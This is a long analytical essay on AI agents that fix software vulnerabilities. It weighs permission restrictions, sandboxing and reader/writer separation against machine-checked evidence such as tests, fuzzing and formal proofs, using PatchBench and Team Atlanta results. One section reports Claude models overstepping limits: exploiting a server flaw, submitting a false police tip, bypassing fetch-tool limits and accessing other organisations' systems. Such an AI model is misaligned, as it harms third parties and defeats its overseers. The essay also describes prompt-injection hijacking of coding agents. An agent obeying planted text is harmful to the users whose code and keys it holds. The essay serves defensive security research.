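A reviewer sees a patch only after the agent has finished. By then the agent has read a stranger's report, opened the stranger's file and run commands, perhaps on a machine that holds the keys for publishing releases. People who favor restricting the agent's access worry most about this earlier stage. They see the agent as a privileged program that reads strangers' text, however good its patches are. They therefore want its safety to depend on limited permissions, so that it can do little damage if it goes wrong, whatever the cause.

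Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, popularised the argument that an agent becomes dangerous when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three makes it much harder for an attacker to steal data by planting text for the agent to read, a technique called prompt injection. Stanfield IT, an IT services firm, repeats the rule in its advice to customers and calls prompt injection unsolved. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* that a researcher got Anthropic's coding agent to run an attacker's code up to 80% of the time.

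A remediation agent can easily have all three, since it may handle undisclosed flaws, read strangers' bug reports and use the internet to download libraries. But the rule mainly addresses data theft. An agent that can't send anything out can still make harmful changes to the code, so it also needs limits on what it can change.

### Mandiant and the cyber agencies

*Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026), published in July by Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, advises companies to treat even their own code as untrusted input, because an attacker can hide instructions in a comment or a library. Czarniak recommends filters to catch such text, but also restrictions on the agent to limit the harm it can do if hijacked.

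*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and government agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, makes a similar case. In one of its scenarios, an agent that installs patches can write almost anywhere on a company's devices. An insider asks it to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch, which may be correct, but it also deletes the logs, because its permissions allow the deletion and nothing checks whether the insider has the authority to order it. Security engineers call this a confused deputy, a trusted program that someone with fewer privileges misuses.

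The agencies are more cautious than Mandiant. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency. Taken literally, this advice would rule out most remediation agents, because fixing a security flaw in widely used software is not low-risk. But the agencies also recommend increasing an agent's autonomy in steps, and would probably be more comfortable with one that only drafts patches in a sandbox.

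Both documents call for human approval as well as limited permissions. Czarniak wants an engineer to review each pull request, and the agencies want a person to approve high-impact actions. They differ from supporters of human review mostly by emphasizing that the damage should stay small even when the reviewer misses something.

### Closing off the workspace

A malicious version of the file attached to the Lantern report might take control of Lantern, so opening it on a developer's laptop would put the laptop at risk. Czarniak recommends running agents in isolated containers with few privileges. If the file takes over Lantern, or the agent runs a destructive command by mistake, the damage should stay inside the container. Teams have to build and maintain these containers. Containers also share the host machine's kernel, so testing kernel flaws generally requires a separate virtual machine.

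Cutting off the network prevents an agent from leaking an undisclosed flaw or accessing other people's systems. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list outgoing connections among the actions that may need human approval. But many projects download libraries while they build. A team can fetch these in advance or keep an approved local store, but the agent still can't look up documentation online. One connection usually has to stay open because the language model runs on its supplier's computers. Czarniak therefore recommends agreements under which the supplier keeps none of the code it receives.

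An agent that opens pull requests also needs a credential. Czarniak recommends short-lived tokens that work only for the repository and branch under review. Somebody who stole such a token for Lantern could not use it on the owner's other projects, and it would soon stop working on Lantern too. The agencies add that agents should not be able to change their own privileges. Narrow tokens slow some legitimate work, since a fix that spans two repositories needs two tokens or two separate jobs.

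### Separating the reader from the writer

The agencies also suggest dividing agents into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. For Lantern, one agent could read the stranger's report and fill in a short form with the affected version, the type of fault and the function that crashed. A second agent would write the patch from the form, the attached file and the code, without seeing the report. Instructions planted in the report would then reach only an agent that cannot edit code.

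This works only if the form is strict. A free-text box would let the stranger's words through, so most fields should be numbers or choices from a fixed list. This loses some useful detail, such as a remark that the crash happens only with pictures from one make of camera. The separation is also incomplete, because the second agent still reads code comments, as well as error messages that may repeat text from the attached file.

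One way to combine these measures for Lantern uses an ordinary program with no language model as the third part, so persuasive text can't change what that part does.

| Part | Reads | Can change | Network access | Credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report reader | The stranger's report | The short form | Language model only | Model access only |
| Patch writer | The form, the attached file and Lantern's code | A disposable copy of Lantern | Language model only | Model access only |
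| Submitter | The finished patch | One new branch | Code-hosting site | A short-lived token for that branch and its pull request |
| Release service | Code that maintainers have merged | The published release | Package site | Publishing and signing keys |

With this arrangement, the first three parts can run without anyone watching each step. A hijacked reader can fill in the form wrongly, and a hijacked writer can produce a bad patch, but neither can publish a release. The form doesn't help with a mistake that no attacker caused, because it would still point the writer to the thumbnail code.

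### From patch to release

A code-hosting site accepts changes to a protected branch only if they meet set conditions, such as passing tests and getting a maintainer's approval. This prevents an agent from writing directly to Lantern's main code. The agent must not be able to edit those conditions, and its edits to tests need watching. It should add a test for overlong captions, but if it could also delete a test that its patch fails without anyone noticing, it could get a bad patch through. Protection slows down any change that has to wait for approval.

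A provenance record identifies the source code and build process that produced a release. The build service signs the record with a key that the agent can't reach, so users can detect a release built from different code. Czarniak recommends that companies follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry framework that sets graded requirements for builds. Projects may have to move their builds to a service that supports signing, and the record is of little use if nobody checks it.

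Teams can also release a fix to a few users first and withdraw it if something breaks. Czarniak recommends automatic rollback because AI-written patches can cause new faults even after tests and human review. But during a staged release of a security fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw while most users are still exposed. A rollback also restores the flaw for everyone who had the fix. If Lantern's fix wrongly rejected captions of exactly 64 bytes, rolling it back would make those captions work again but also bring back the vulnerability. A website's owner can roll back quickly, but Lantern's maintainers can't undo the update in every program that has already adopted it.

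### Claude's actions on real websites

Permissions matter even when nobody is attacking the agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved websites of US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

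According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July, it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, indicating that it might have information about one of them. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who learned of it from Anthropic more than eleven weeks later. A browser that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the submission.

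Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. The company is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has also cut live web access for internal evaluations. Anthropic had already deployed a classifier, a program that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

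A remediation agent would often have a reason to look for workarounds, such as when a build fails because a library is missing or a test needs a service that the sandbox can't reach. The cyber agencies sensibly recommend that agents stop and ask a person when they are uncertain, but the October cases are a good reason not to rely on agents to do so. Those cases also show that some restrictions are too weak to stop a model that keeps trying.

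Sometimes the intended restriction is missing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four earlier and more serious cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each, Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four, which dated from January 2026 and was found in August. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. A team that relies on an isolated workspace should therefore test the isolation before a job starts, for example by having an ordinary script try to reach the internet.

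### Flaws that a restricted agent can't test

The main objection to tight restrictions is that they can stop an agent from reproducing a flaw, which it has to do before it can test a fix. Reproducing a flaw is easy in Lantern, where the agent needs only one program and one file, and the sanitizer reports the error. Many flaws in company software are harder to reproduce. Suppose a customer can see another customer's invoices, but only when the login service, the database and the billing service are all running. An agent restricted to a container with only the billing code can't reproduce that flaw.

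Czarniak argues that agents do well when a test has a clear result, such as a crash, and poorly when they have to judge whether one service should have trusted another. Czarniak blames this on missing context, since the code rarely records everything a business intended. Looser permissions would therefore not fully solve the problem, but they would still help in the invoice example, where the agent needs somewhere to run all three services.

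Supporters of restrictions can reply that the team should build a copy of the whole system with invented customers. Czarniak recommends test environments with synthetic data for this kind of work. Such a copy keeps real customers' data away from the agent, but somebody has to keep it up to date, and it will miss faults that depend on oddities in the real records. The expense is reasonable for a large company, but a small team may find it cheaper to have an engineer reproduce such faults by hand.

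Restrictions can also hide real flaws. To save engineers' time, Czarniak suggests discarding a finding if the agent fails to prove it in the sandbox. This filter is reasonable for crashes in a program like Lantern. But the agent might fail to prove the invoice flaw only because the sandbox lacks the other two services, and the team would then discard a real vulnerability. A person should review findings of this kind when the test fails, though this brings back some of the work the filter was meant to remove.

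### A wrong patch within the rules

Restricting an agent's permissions doesn't ensure that its patch is correct. The agent can write Lantern's thumbnail patch in an isolated workspace with no network access and submit it with a token that works for only one branch. The patch passes the protected branch's tests, and if a maintainer approves it, the build service signs an accurate record of where the release came from. The full-picture view is still vulnerable, even though every restriction worked.

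## The case for machine-checked evidence over human review

Lantern's thumbnail patch gets through because no test opens an overlong caption in the full-picture view and the maintainer who approves the patch doesn't think of that case. Advocates of machine-checked evidence would focus on the missing test. They think human reviewers are too slow and miss too much to be the main safeguard when agents write thousands of fixes. They want each fix to come with evidence that a computer can recheck, from test results up to a mathematical proof.

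Many proponents of machine-checked evidence work in formal methods, the use of mathematics to establish what software does. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. *lf-lean*, from the verification start-up Theorem, argues that machine checking becomes necessary once people can't review all the code that AI produces. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* goes further and suggests proving that vulnerabilities are absent instead of racing to patch the next one. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI laboratory Anthropic, makes a similar argument. All three companies have a commercial interest in this approach, because Galois and Theorem work on verification and Anthropic sells the model that writes the proofs.

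Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is a more cautious supporter. Keles has long argued that people can get only as much out of AI as they can verify, but favours testing alongside proofs and is not much reassured to hear that a system is "formally verified".

### Five checks that run the program

The weakest check rebuilds the program with the patch and reruns the proof-of-concept input. This shows only that the code compiles and that one input no longer triggers the fault, so a patch that disables the whole feature would also pass.

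Running a project's tests gives some protection to its features, but only to those that have tests. Tests also tend to use ordinary inputs, while triggering a vulnerability usually takes an unusual one. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (Bai, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes a patch for a program that put outside text into operating-system commands. The agent added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call. The tests still passed because they contained only harmless text.

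A team can also try variant PoCs, other inputs that trigger the same flaw. For Lantern, these would be files with overlong captions of various lengths, opened in both views. Variants are good at exposing a check that is too weak but less good at exposing a forgotten path, because whoever makes them may have forgotten it too.

Fuzzing the patched program depends less on anyone guessing where the problem is. It can find a path that nobody considered, or a crash that the patch introduced. But a fuzzer reaches only the code that its harness calls, and it usually detects only crashes and similar faults. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which software breaks the unstated rules for how it should work. These bugs, such as one that lets a customer see another customer's invoices, rarely cause a failure that automated tools can detect.

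In a further check, a script runs the old and patched versions of Lantern on the same ordinary, harmless pictures and lists every difference in the output. This check needs no reference fix, unlike the comparison in PatchBench, because the old version already handles ordinary pictures correctly. It gives no evidence that the vulnerability is gone. Somebody also has to decide which inputs count as harmless, because the patched version should handle some files differently, such as one with a 65-byte caption.

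Here is how three wrong patches for Lantern would fare:

| Check | Length check in the thumbnail code only | Captions deleted | Length check that also rejects exactly 64 bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild and replay the PoC | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Project tests | Passes | Fails if a test looks for a caption | Fails if a test uses a 64-byte caption |
| Variant PoCs | Fails if a variant opens the full-picture view | Passes | Passes |
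| Fuzzing | Fails if the harness opens the full-picture view | Passes | Passes |
| Comparison on harmless inputs | Passes | Fails if a sample picture has a caption | Fails if a sample picture has a 64-byte caption |

A project that ran all five would have a decent chance of stopping each of these patches. But every "if" in the table depends on someone choosing the right inputs or writing the right harness.

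### Team Atlanta's 630 patches

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) indicates how many flawed patches pass the two weakest checks. Members of the team, which won AIxCC, took 63 crashes from the contest's final, across 24 C and Java projects, and gave them to ten combinations of coding agent and model, all current in February 2026. Each agent received the code, a crashing input and the crash log, and had up to three attempts. After each attempt, a script compiled the patch, ran the project's tests and replayed the crash, and the agent saw any error. The team then reviewed all 630 resulting patches by hand.

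The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws and the weakest about 36. The 2025 baseline, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, fixed 33. Even for the best combinations, about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong, compared with about 38% for the baseline.

Those percentages imply that roughly 53 of the baseline's patches passed the automatic checks, compared with about 56 for the best agents of 2026. The number of wrong patches among them fell from about 20 to about 11. Most of the improvement therefore came from correct patches replacing wrong ones that would also have passed, so a company that tracked only its pass rate would hardly have noticed it.

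Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so a gap of one or two patches between agents could be due to chance. The model mattered more than the agent software around it. Much stronger models have come out since February, so the error rate is probably lower now.

The team sorted the 145 wrong patches that had passed, putting some in more than one category. The largest group, 55 patches, changed or broke normal behaviour, for example by adding a correct check along with an early exit that skipped later work. In the next two groups, 38 patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and 28 added a check that was too weak. Better tests could in principle have caught most of these. Comparing behaviour on harmless inputs suits the first group, and variant PoCs or fuzzing suit the other two.

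Some of the remaining cases required judgement that tests can't replace. One challenge was based on Log4j, a Java logging library that could fetch data from addresses named in a log message. Many agents restricted the fetching to certain protocols, but the right fix was to disable it entirely, which an agent can't learn from a crash.

### A second model as judge

A language model can review a patch. Unlike a test, it can check code that nobody has run, so it might find that Lantern copies captions in two places. It can also check for broken rules that cause no crash. Anthropic tested four ways of using models to find logic bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. But a model's review is weaker evidence than a test result, and a second model may make the same mistakes as the first.

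The best evidence for model judges comes from Team Atlanta's second experiment. The team collected the patches that several agents had written for the same flaw, kept those that passed the automatic checks, and had a model pick the one most likely to be correct. The team told the model only that the patches had passed and might still be wrong. On flaws where at least one candidate was wrong, the model's picks beat every individual agent for almost every group size from three to ten, and tied with the best agent at the remaining sizes. Three agents were generally enough. Team Atlanta thinks comparing patches helps because a clean repair of the root cause stands out next to a patch that adds many extra checks.

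Picking the best patch is easier than deciding whether any patch is good enough to merge. The model in this experiment had to pick one, even if all the candidates were wrong. This difference matters because agents tend to fail on the same flaws. If the 145 wrong patches had been spread at random among the 630, only about five of the 63 flaws would have had no wrong patches. Instead, 29 had none, and the other 34 averaged more than four each. If three agents all write Lantern's thumbnail patch, the judge has no different patch to compare it with.

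Bai and colleagues provide the main evidence against AI reviewers. They ran seven agent systems on 150 Python tasks, a mix of repairs and requests for secure code, and got 1,030 usable runs. In 170 of these, the code passed the functional checks but was insecure. Systems that divide the work among agents in roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer produced 115 of the 170. Of those 115, 87 followed patterns in which a reviewer let the flaw through. In one case, the planner did not specify that users must be kept inside a safe folder, the engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the code because it met every requirement in the plan.

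This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Bai and colleagues examined only the flaws that reached the final output, so they can't say what share the reviewers caught. They also gave the agents no extra security instructions, so the study is a poor test of a reviewer dedicated to finding security flaws.

Results with newer models are still mixed. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) cite research in which model judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications, the formal statements of what a program should do. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, an account of its own work, the blockchain company Category Labs reports that formal verification found bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 had overlooked. Model judges therefore seem well worth using to rank patches or flag doubtful ones for a person to read,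 but merging a patch on a model's approval alone is much harder to justify.

### Proving a property

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification for every input, rather than testing a sample of them. Someone first writes the specification, and a mathematical model of the computer defines what each instruction does. The proof then shows that the program's instructions satisfy the specification, and a small program called a proof checker confirms every step.

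In Lantern's case, the proof has to show that whenever the program copies a caption, the caption's length is at most 64. This is easy if the program checks the length first, because it then never reaches the copying step with a longer caption. With the thumbnail patch, the argument works for thumbnails but fails for the full-picture view, where nothing limits the length.

Machine-checked proofs used to take enormous effort. Tolmach and Klaus give the example of seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines, whose proof took years of expert work. Language models are well suited to writing proofs because their mistakes do little harm. As Kleppmann points out, the checker will reject a nonsensical proof, and the agent has to try again. A valid proof from a hijacked agent is as good as one from an honest expert, provided the agent can't alter the specification or the checker.

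Anthropic and Theorem tried machine-checked proofs on 123 open-source libraries from OSS-Fuzz, Google's service for fuzzing open-source software. The project turned the expected results of the libraries' existing fuzz tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the specifications require the compiled test program to exit normally on any input under 64 MB, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition that the programmers wrote into the code). A fuzzer may try billions of inputs, but the proofs cover every possible input under 64 MB, and the number of those has more than 150 million digits.

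The work took a few weeks. It produced about 180 million lines of proof, according to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026). No person could read that much, but only the checker needs to. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (OpenNET, 2026). One of them, in the XML-reading library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, the same kind of flaw as Lantern's.

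The guarantee applies only to single-threaded programs with a fixed memory budget, running on a mathematical model of Linux and of RISC-V, a chip design that few servers or laptops use. OpenNET adds that the guarantee does not cover dynamically linked libraries or misbehaving hardware. Anthropic could not prove some of its targets and is publishing their specifications.

The restriction to RISC-V may not last long. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports a machine-checked proof covering a whole Linux program for x86 chips, which are harder to model than RISC-V chips but far more common.

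The fuzz tests impose a limit that is harder to remove. If Lantern's only fuzz test makes thumbnails, the thumbnail patch could have a valid proof while the full-picture view remained vulnerable. A patch that deleted captions would also satisfy the property, since a program without captions can't crash while processing them.

### A proof covers only what someone specified

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, explain that a proof checker can't establish whether the mathematical model matches the real program. When researchers asked Claude to model etcd, a widely used database, it essentially reproduced the model from a well-known paper on the method etcd uses. The result passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Anthropic and Theorem reduced this risk by working on the compiled program instead of a model's description of it.

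The specification may also fail to match what people want. Tolmach and Klaus describe an AI tool that had to express a deliberately false claim in formal mathematics: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The tool added the assumption that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and any claim that starts from an impossible condition is automatically true, so the added assumption made the false claim provable.

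A remediation agent could make a similar mistake without meaning any harm. It might prove that Lantern never writes past its caption memory when captions have at most 64 bytes, which was already true before the patch.

Even a sound proof doesn't rule out bugs in what it doesn't cover. According to *who watches the watchers*, ten agents built and proved lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library, without human help. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a later fuzzing campaign that ran lean-zip 105 million times and found no memory errors in the proved code. The campaign did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover, one of them in the runtime, the supporting code that lean-zip runs on. The result is impressive for the proofs but also a good reason to keep fuzzing. Bhargavan (2026), in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, wants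 developers to tell users exactly what they verified, against which specification and on what assumptions.

Cryptography is the easiest case because published standards already specify what the code must compute, whereas Lantern has no such standard. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs that code meets specifications taken from published standards. Apple publishes its proofs for two new encryption and signature algorithms so that outside experts can examine them.

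Someone therefore still has to read the specification, but not every patch. A Lantern maintainer could state once that no file may make the program write outside its memory, and that captions of up to 64 bytes must appear unchanged in both views. Every later patch would have to satisfy both requirements. Theorem argues more generally that people define the specification once, and the amount of human oversight then stays constant however many tasks the machines complete.

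Machine-checked evidence works best when one statement fits many programs. "No input causes a memory error" means the same thing for an image library as for an XML reader, which is how Anthropic and Theorem could cover 123 libraries in a few weeks. But a rule like "no customer sees another customer's invoices" depends on who each company counts as a customer and which accountants have permission to look, so someone who knows the business has to write it before a machine can check it.

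## How often agents' patches are wrong although the tests pass

Researchers found plausible but wrong patches well before language models could write code. GenProg, the best-known early repair system, made many small changes to a faulty program, recombined the promising ones and ran the project's tests on each result until a version passed. Its developers reported their main result in the title of a 2012 paper, "Fixing 55 out of 105 bugs for $8 each". Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) checked this result and those of two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness*.

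Most of the patches failed the projects' own tests, but errors in the evaluation software had hidden this. According to *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2016), 110 of GenProg's patches did pass, but only 5 of those were correct. GenProg had correct patches for 2 of the 105 bugs, and patches that passed the tests but were wrong for another 16. RSRepair had 4 correct patches out of 44 that passed, and AE had 3 out of 27.

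Most of the plausible patches just deleted functionality. Qi and colleagues therefore built Kali, a system that can only delete, and it produced at least as many plausible patches and correct patches as the earlier systems. The results were better for ClearView, which learns what normally holds true while a program runs and uses this to patch the running program. Qi and colleagues judged that it had successfully patched 9 of 10 security vulnerabilities, at least 4 of them correctly.

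Today's agents understand code far better than GenProg did, so its error rates are only of historical interest. But many agents still stop at the first patch that passes, so they can accept a wrong patch, as GenProg did, when the checks are weak.

### An argument count in mruby

The mruby flaw, CVE-2022-1276, is an example of how a capable agent can go wrong. In mruby, a compiler translates a Ruby program into simpler instructions, and a virtual machine then carries them out. The compiler and virtual machine have to agree on how to pass the arguments of a method call. The compiler puts each argument in its own slot if there are 14 or fewer, but packs them all into an array in a single slot if there are 15 or more.

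The fault affected assignments that also have a keyword argument (one passed by name). The keyword argument and the assigned value take two of the slots, so the compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, when the total reaches 15. One line of the compiler set this limit correctly, but a later line compared the count with 14. With exactly 13 ordinary arguments, the compiler therefore left all 15 unpacked.

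Because the argument count was 15, the virtual machine treated the value in the first slot as the address of an array and read memory outside the proper area. The sanitizer reported a crash in the virtual machine. The compiler could not appear in that report because it had already finished running.

mruby's developers corrected the comparison in the compiler. The agent's patch, which Shen and colleagues analyse in their PatchBench paper, instead made the virtual machine check that the first slot really held an array. The reported input no longer crashed, but the patch fails in two ways:

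- It protects only one of several routines that read arguments. A similar assignment to part of an array, instead of part of a string, still reads outside the proper memory.
- If the first argument happens to be a genuine array, the check lets it through. The virtual machine unpacks that array as if it were the whole argument list, and the method works out its answer from the wrong values. Nothing crashes, so a sanitizer has nothing to report.

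The agent had made the same kind of mistake as in Lantern's thumbnail patch, and it is a common one. Shen and colleagues ran OpenAI's coding agent Codex, with the model GPT-5.6 Sol, on SEC-bench, an earlier set of 300 real C and C++ vulnerabilities. Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks, because SEC-bench tests a patch only by replaying the original PoC. In 81% of cases, its patch changed a function listed in the crash report. For 92 of the tasks, the developers' fix changed none of those functions, but 64% of Codex's patches for these tasks still changed one.

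### Fixes the model may have seen before

A high score on old vulnerabilities could also come from memory, since their fixes are public and probably in the models' training data. To look for this, Shen and colleagues measured how closely each agent's patch resembled the developers' fix, using the score

0.3*T* + 0.3*K* + 0.2*S* + 0.2*D*

where each part runs from 0 to 1. *T* is the overlap in words and symbols between the two changes, and *K* is the same overlap with more weight on programming keywords. *S* compares the structure of the surrounding code, and *D* compares how data moves through it. They counted a patch as memorised if it scored above 0.75.

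By this measure, 25% of the agents' patches on SEC-bench were memorised. The figure was 11% when the same models saw only the vulnerable code and could not explore the project or run anything. Shen and colleagues suspect that the extra context helps a model recall the fix.

An agent may write a patch that closely matches a known fix without having remembered it. Two programmers who both notice a missing length check will often write nearly the same line, and agents with more context may be right more often. The researchers tested their score against human judgement, but the judges decided whether two patches were alike, not whether a model had remembered one. The 25% therefore probably includes some fixes that agents worked out for themselves. It would also leave out cases where an agent remembered where the fault was but wrote its own repair.

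### How PatchBench tests a patch

PatchBench, which Shen and colleagues released in September 2026, has 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. They chose vulnerabilities whose fix lies outside the functions in the crash report, so an agent can't find the right place to patch just by reading the report.

To counter memorisation, they then put each flaw into the newest version of the project where the developers' fix could still be reversed. They also rewrote the code around the flaw, for example by renaming variables and restructuring loops, so that the old fix would no longer apply. After these changes, at most 1.4% of the patches from three representative agents counted as memorised. This suggests that the changes worked, although harder tasks would also have led to fewer patches that matched the developers' fix.

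Developers' fixes can also be wrong. In one case, the supposed fix for a memory error in the graphics library Skia only changed how the fuzzer's input was read. The researchers therefore checked every fix by hand. They discarded tasks whose fix missed the root cause and removed unrelated changes from the remaining fixes.

For each task, they ran two fuzzers for ten minutes each to generate more inputs. One started from the PoC and stayed close to its path through the program, and it found a median of 33 new crashing inputs. The other explored more widely and found 4. PatchBench counts a patch as valid only if it meets all of these conditions:

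- No input that crashed the vulnerable program still causes a sanitizer error.
- No harmless input causes a sanitizer error.
- On harmless inputs, the output matches that of the program with the reference fix.
- The program passes every unit test that it passes with the reference fix.

### From 97% to under 60%

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents. These are the results for eight of them, as percentages of the 213 tasks. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent that can use different models.

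| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops all the crashing inputs | Valid patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2 | 81.7 | 59.2 |
| OpenHands with GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.1 | 81.2 | 58.2 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7 | 75.6 | 56.8 |
| Atlantis | 92.0 | 70.9 | 48.4 |
| OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9 | 61.0 | 44.1 |
| Buttercup with GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.3 | 58.2 | 42.7 |
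| OpenHands with GPT-5 | 96.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| RoboDuck with GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 39.9 | 29.6 |

Even for the top three agents, about 40% of the patches that stopped the original crash were wrong. All the agents failed on the same 67 tasks. Raising the spending limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's score only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

A real project would usually run its own tests as well as the PoC. Codex's patches passed the unit tests on 89.7% of tasks, and between 87% and 90% passed both the unit tests and the PoC. Only 59% were valid, so about a third of the patches that passed both checks were wrong.

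As in Team Atlanta's tests, newer models do better, but a weak check shows little of the improvement. When OpenHands used GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-5, the share of tasks where it stopped the original crash rose by only two percentage points, but its share of valid patches rose by 16. The stronger models released since would probably do better still.

The specialised systems from DARPA's contest did worse than general coding agents running on the same model. Shen and colleagues blame designs that made up for the weaknesses of older models. For instance, one of Atlantis's patching agents can change only one function at a time. Buttercup produced no patch in nearly a quarter of tasks because its search component failed to find the relevant code.

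A review of all 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison found that every one was wrong, so the comparison did not reject good Codex patches just for behaving slightly differently from the reference. The checks are, if anything, slightly lenient, since about 7% of the patches from Codex and Atlantis that passed all of them still left part of the root cause in place.

The bigger reservation is that PatchBench is hard by design. SEC-bench did not select for fixes that lie outside the crash report, and the developers' fix did so in only about three in ten of its tasks. Agents should therefore make fewer errors on ordinary memory flaws than on PatchBench. The agents were also given commands for compiling the program and replaying the PoC, but none for running the unit tests. Some of them would probably have corrected more of their mistakes if they had been told how to run those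 tests.

### Reading the patches by hand

Zhang and colleagues checked patches more directly by running two baseline agents on the flaws from DARPA's final and having two people independently read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The reading took two person-weeks. One agent was the Claude Code baseline from Team Atlanta's comparison. The other was MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Atlantis, running on the same early-2025 model.

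Claude Code's error rate was 38%, because 20 of its 53 results that passed the automated checks were rejected. MultiRetrieval's was 46%, or 26 of 57. These totals appear to count flaws rather than individual patches, since Claude Code's 20 rejections and the 33 flaws it fixed add up to 53. Each agent had three runs at every flaw, and one correct patch was enough for the flaw to count as fixed, so the error rate for individual patches was probably higher.

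Zhang and colleagues sort the mistakes into five types:

| Type of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong root cause | PDFBox, a library for PDF files, could get stuck in an endless loop. Agents limited the number of repetitions and left the faulty loop as it was. |
| Incomplete fix | Attackers could make an XML parser in PDFBox fetch outside files. Agents tightened its settings but missed a critical one. |
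| Changed behaviour | A patch for the image library libavif stopped a memory error but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures, because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels. |
| New bug | In systemd, which manages services on Linux, a patch for a double release of memory removed a release that the program needed, so it leaked memory. |
| Missing domain knowledge | In Wireshark, patches confused the length that a packet gives for itself with the length that the program had verified. |

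In PatchBench, 81 Codex patches stopped the original crash but were not valid. Of these, 41 added a local check that covered only some of the ways to trigger the flaw. In the chemistry library RDKit, for example, Codex enlarged one array just before it overflowed, but the same bad values could still reach other arrays. Buttercup stopped an overflow in nDPI, which identifies network traffic, by deleting all the code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

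Incomplete checks were the most common mistake on PatchBench, but changed behaviour was the most common in Team Atlanta's later review of the contest flaws. The choice of tasks may explain the difference. When the real fault is far from the crash, an agent that works near the crash will usually miss some of the paths that trigger the fault.

The contest finalists' patch accuracy ranged from 23% for Fuzzing Brain to 100% for Shellphish. These figures measure something different from the manual review, because the organisers looked for the smallest set of patches that covered all the flaws and counted any redundant patch as inaccurate, even if it worked. Some of the patches that lowered Theori's and Fuzzing Brain's accuracy may therefore have been good. The organisers also excluded patches that failed the functional tests, which may have raised the accuracy figures.

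Shellphish's perfect score comes from only 11 patches. A system whose patches were right 80% of the time would get all 11 right about once in twelve tries. Shellphish also fuzzed each patched program for five minutes before submitting, which may have improved its score.

### New vulnerabilities in ordinary bug fixes

*Are AI-Generated Fixes Secure?* (Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee, 2025) is the largest study of AI-generated patches that open new security holes. It uses SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues from Python projects and the changes that resolved them. Most of the issues are ordinary bugs or feature requests, so the study is more about general programming than vulnerability repair.

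Sajadi and colleagues had Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, write code for more than 20,000 issues. They ran three scanning tools on the files before and after each change, and counted a new vulnerability only if at least two tools agreed. Llama's changes introduced 185 new vulnerabilities, compared with 20 in the developers' own changes. In one case, the task was to improve password hashing, which stores passwords in scrambled form. Llama did not use the project's strong existing method and wrote a weaker one, with a password check that used the outdated MD5 algorithm.

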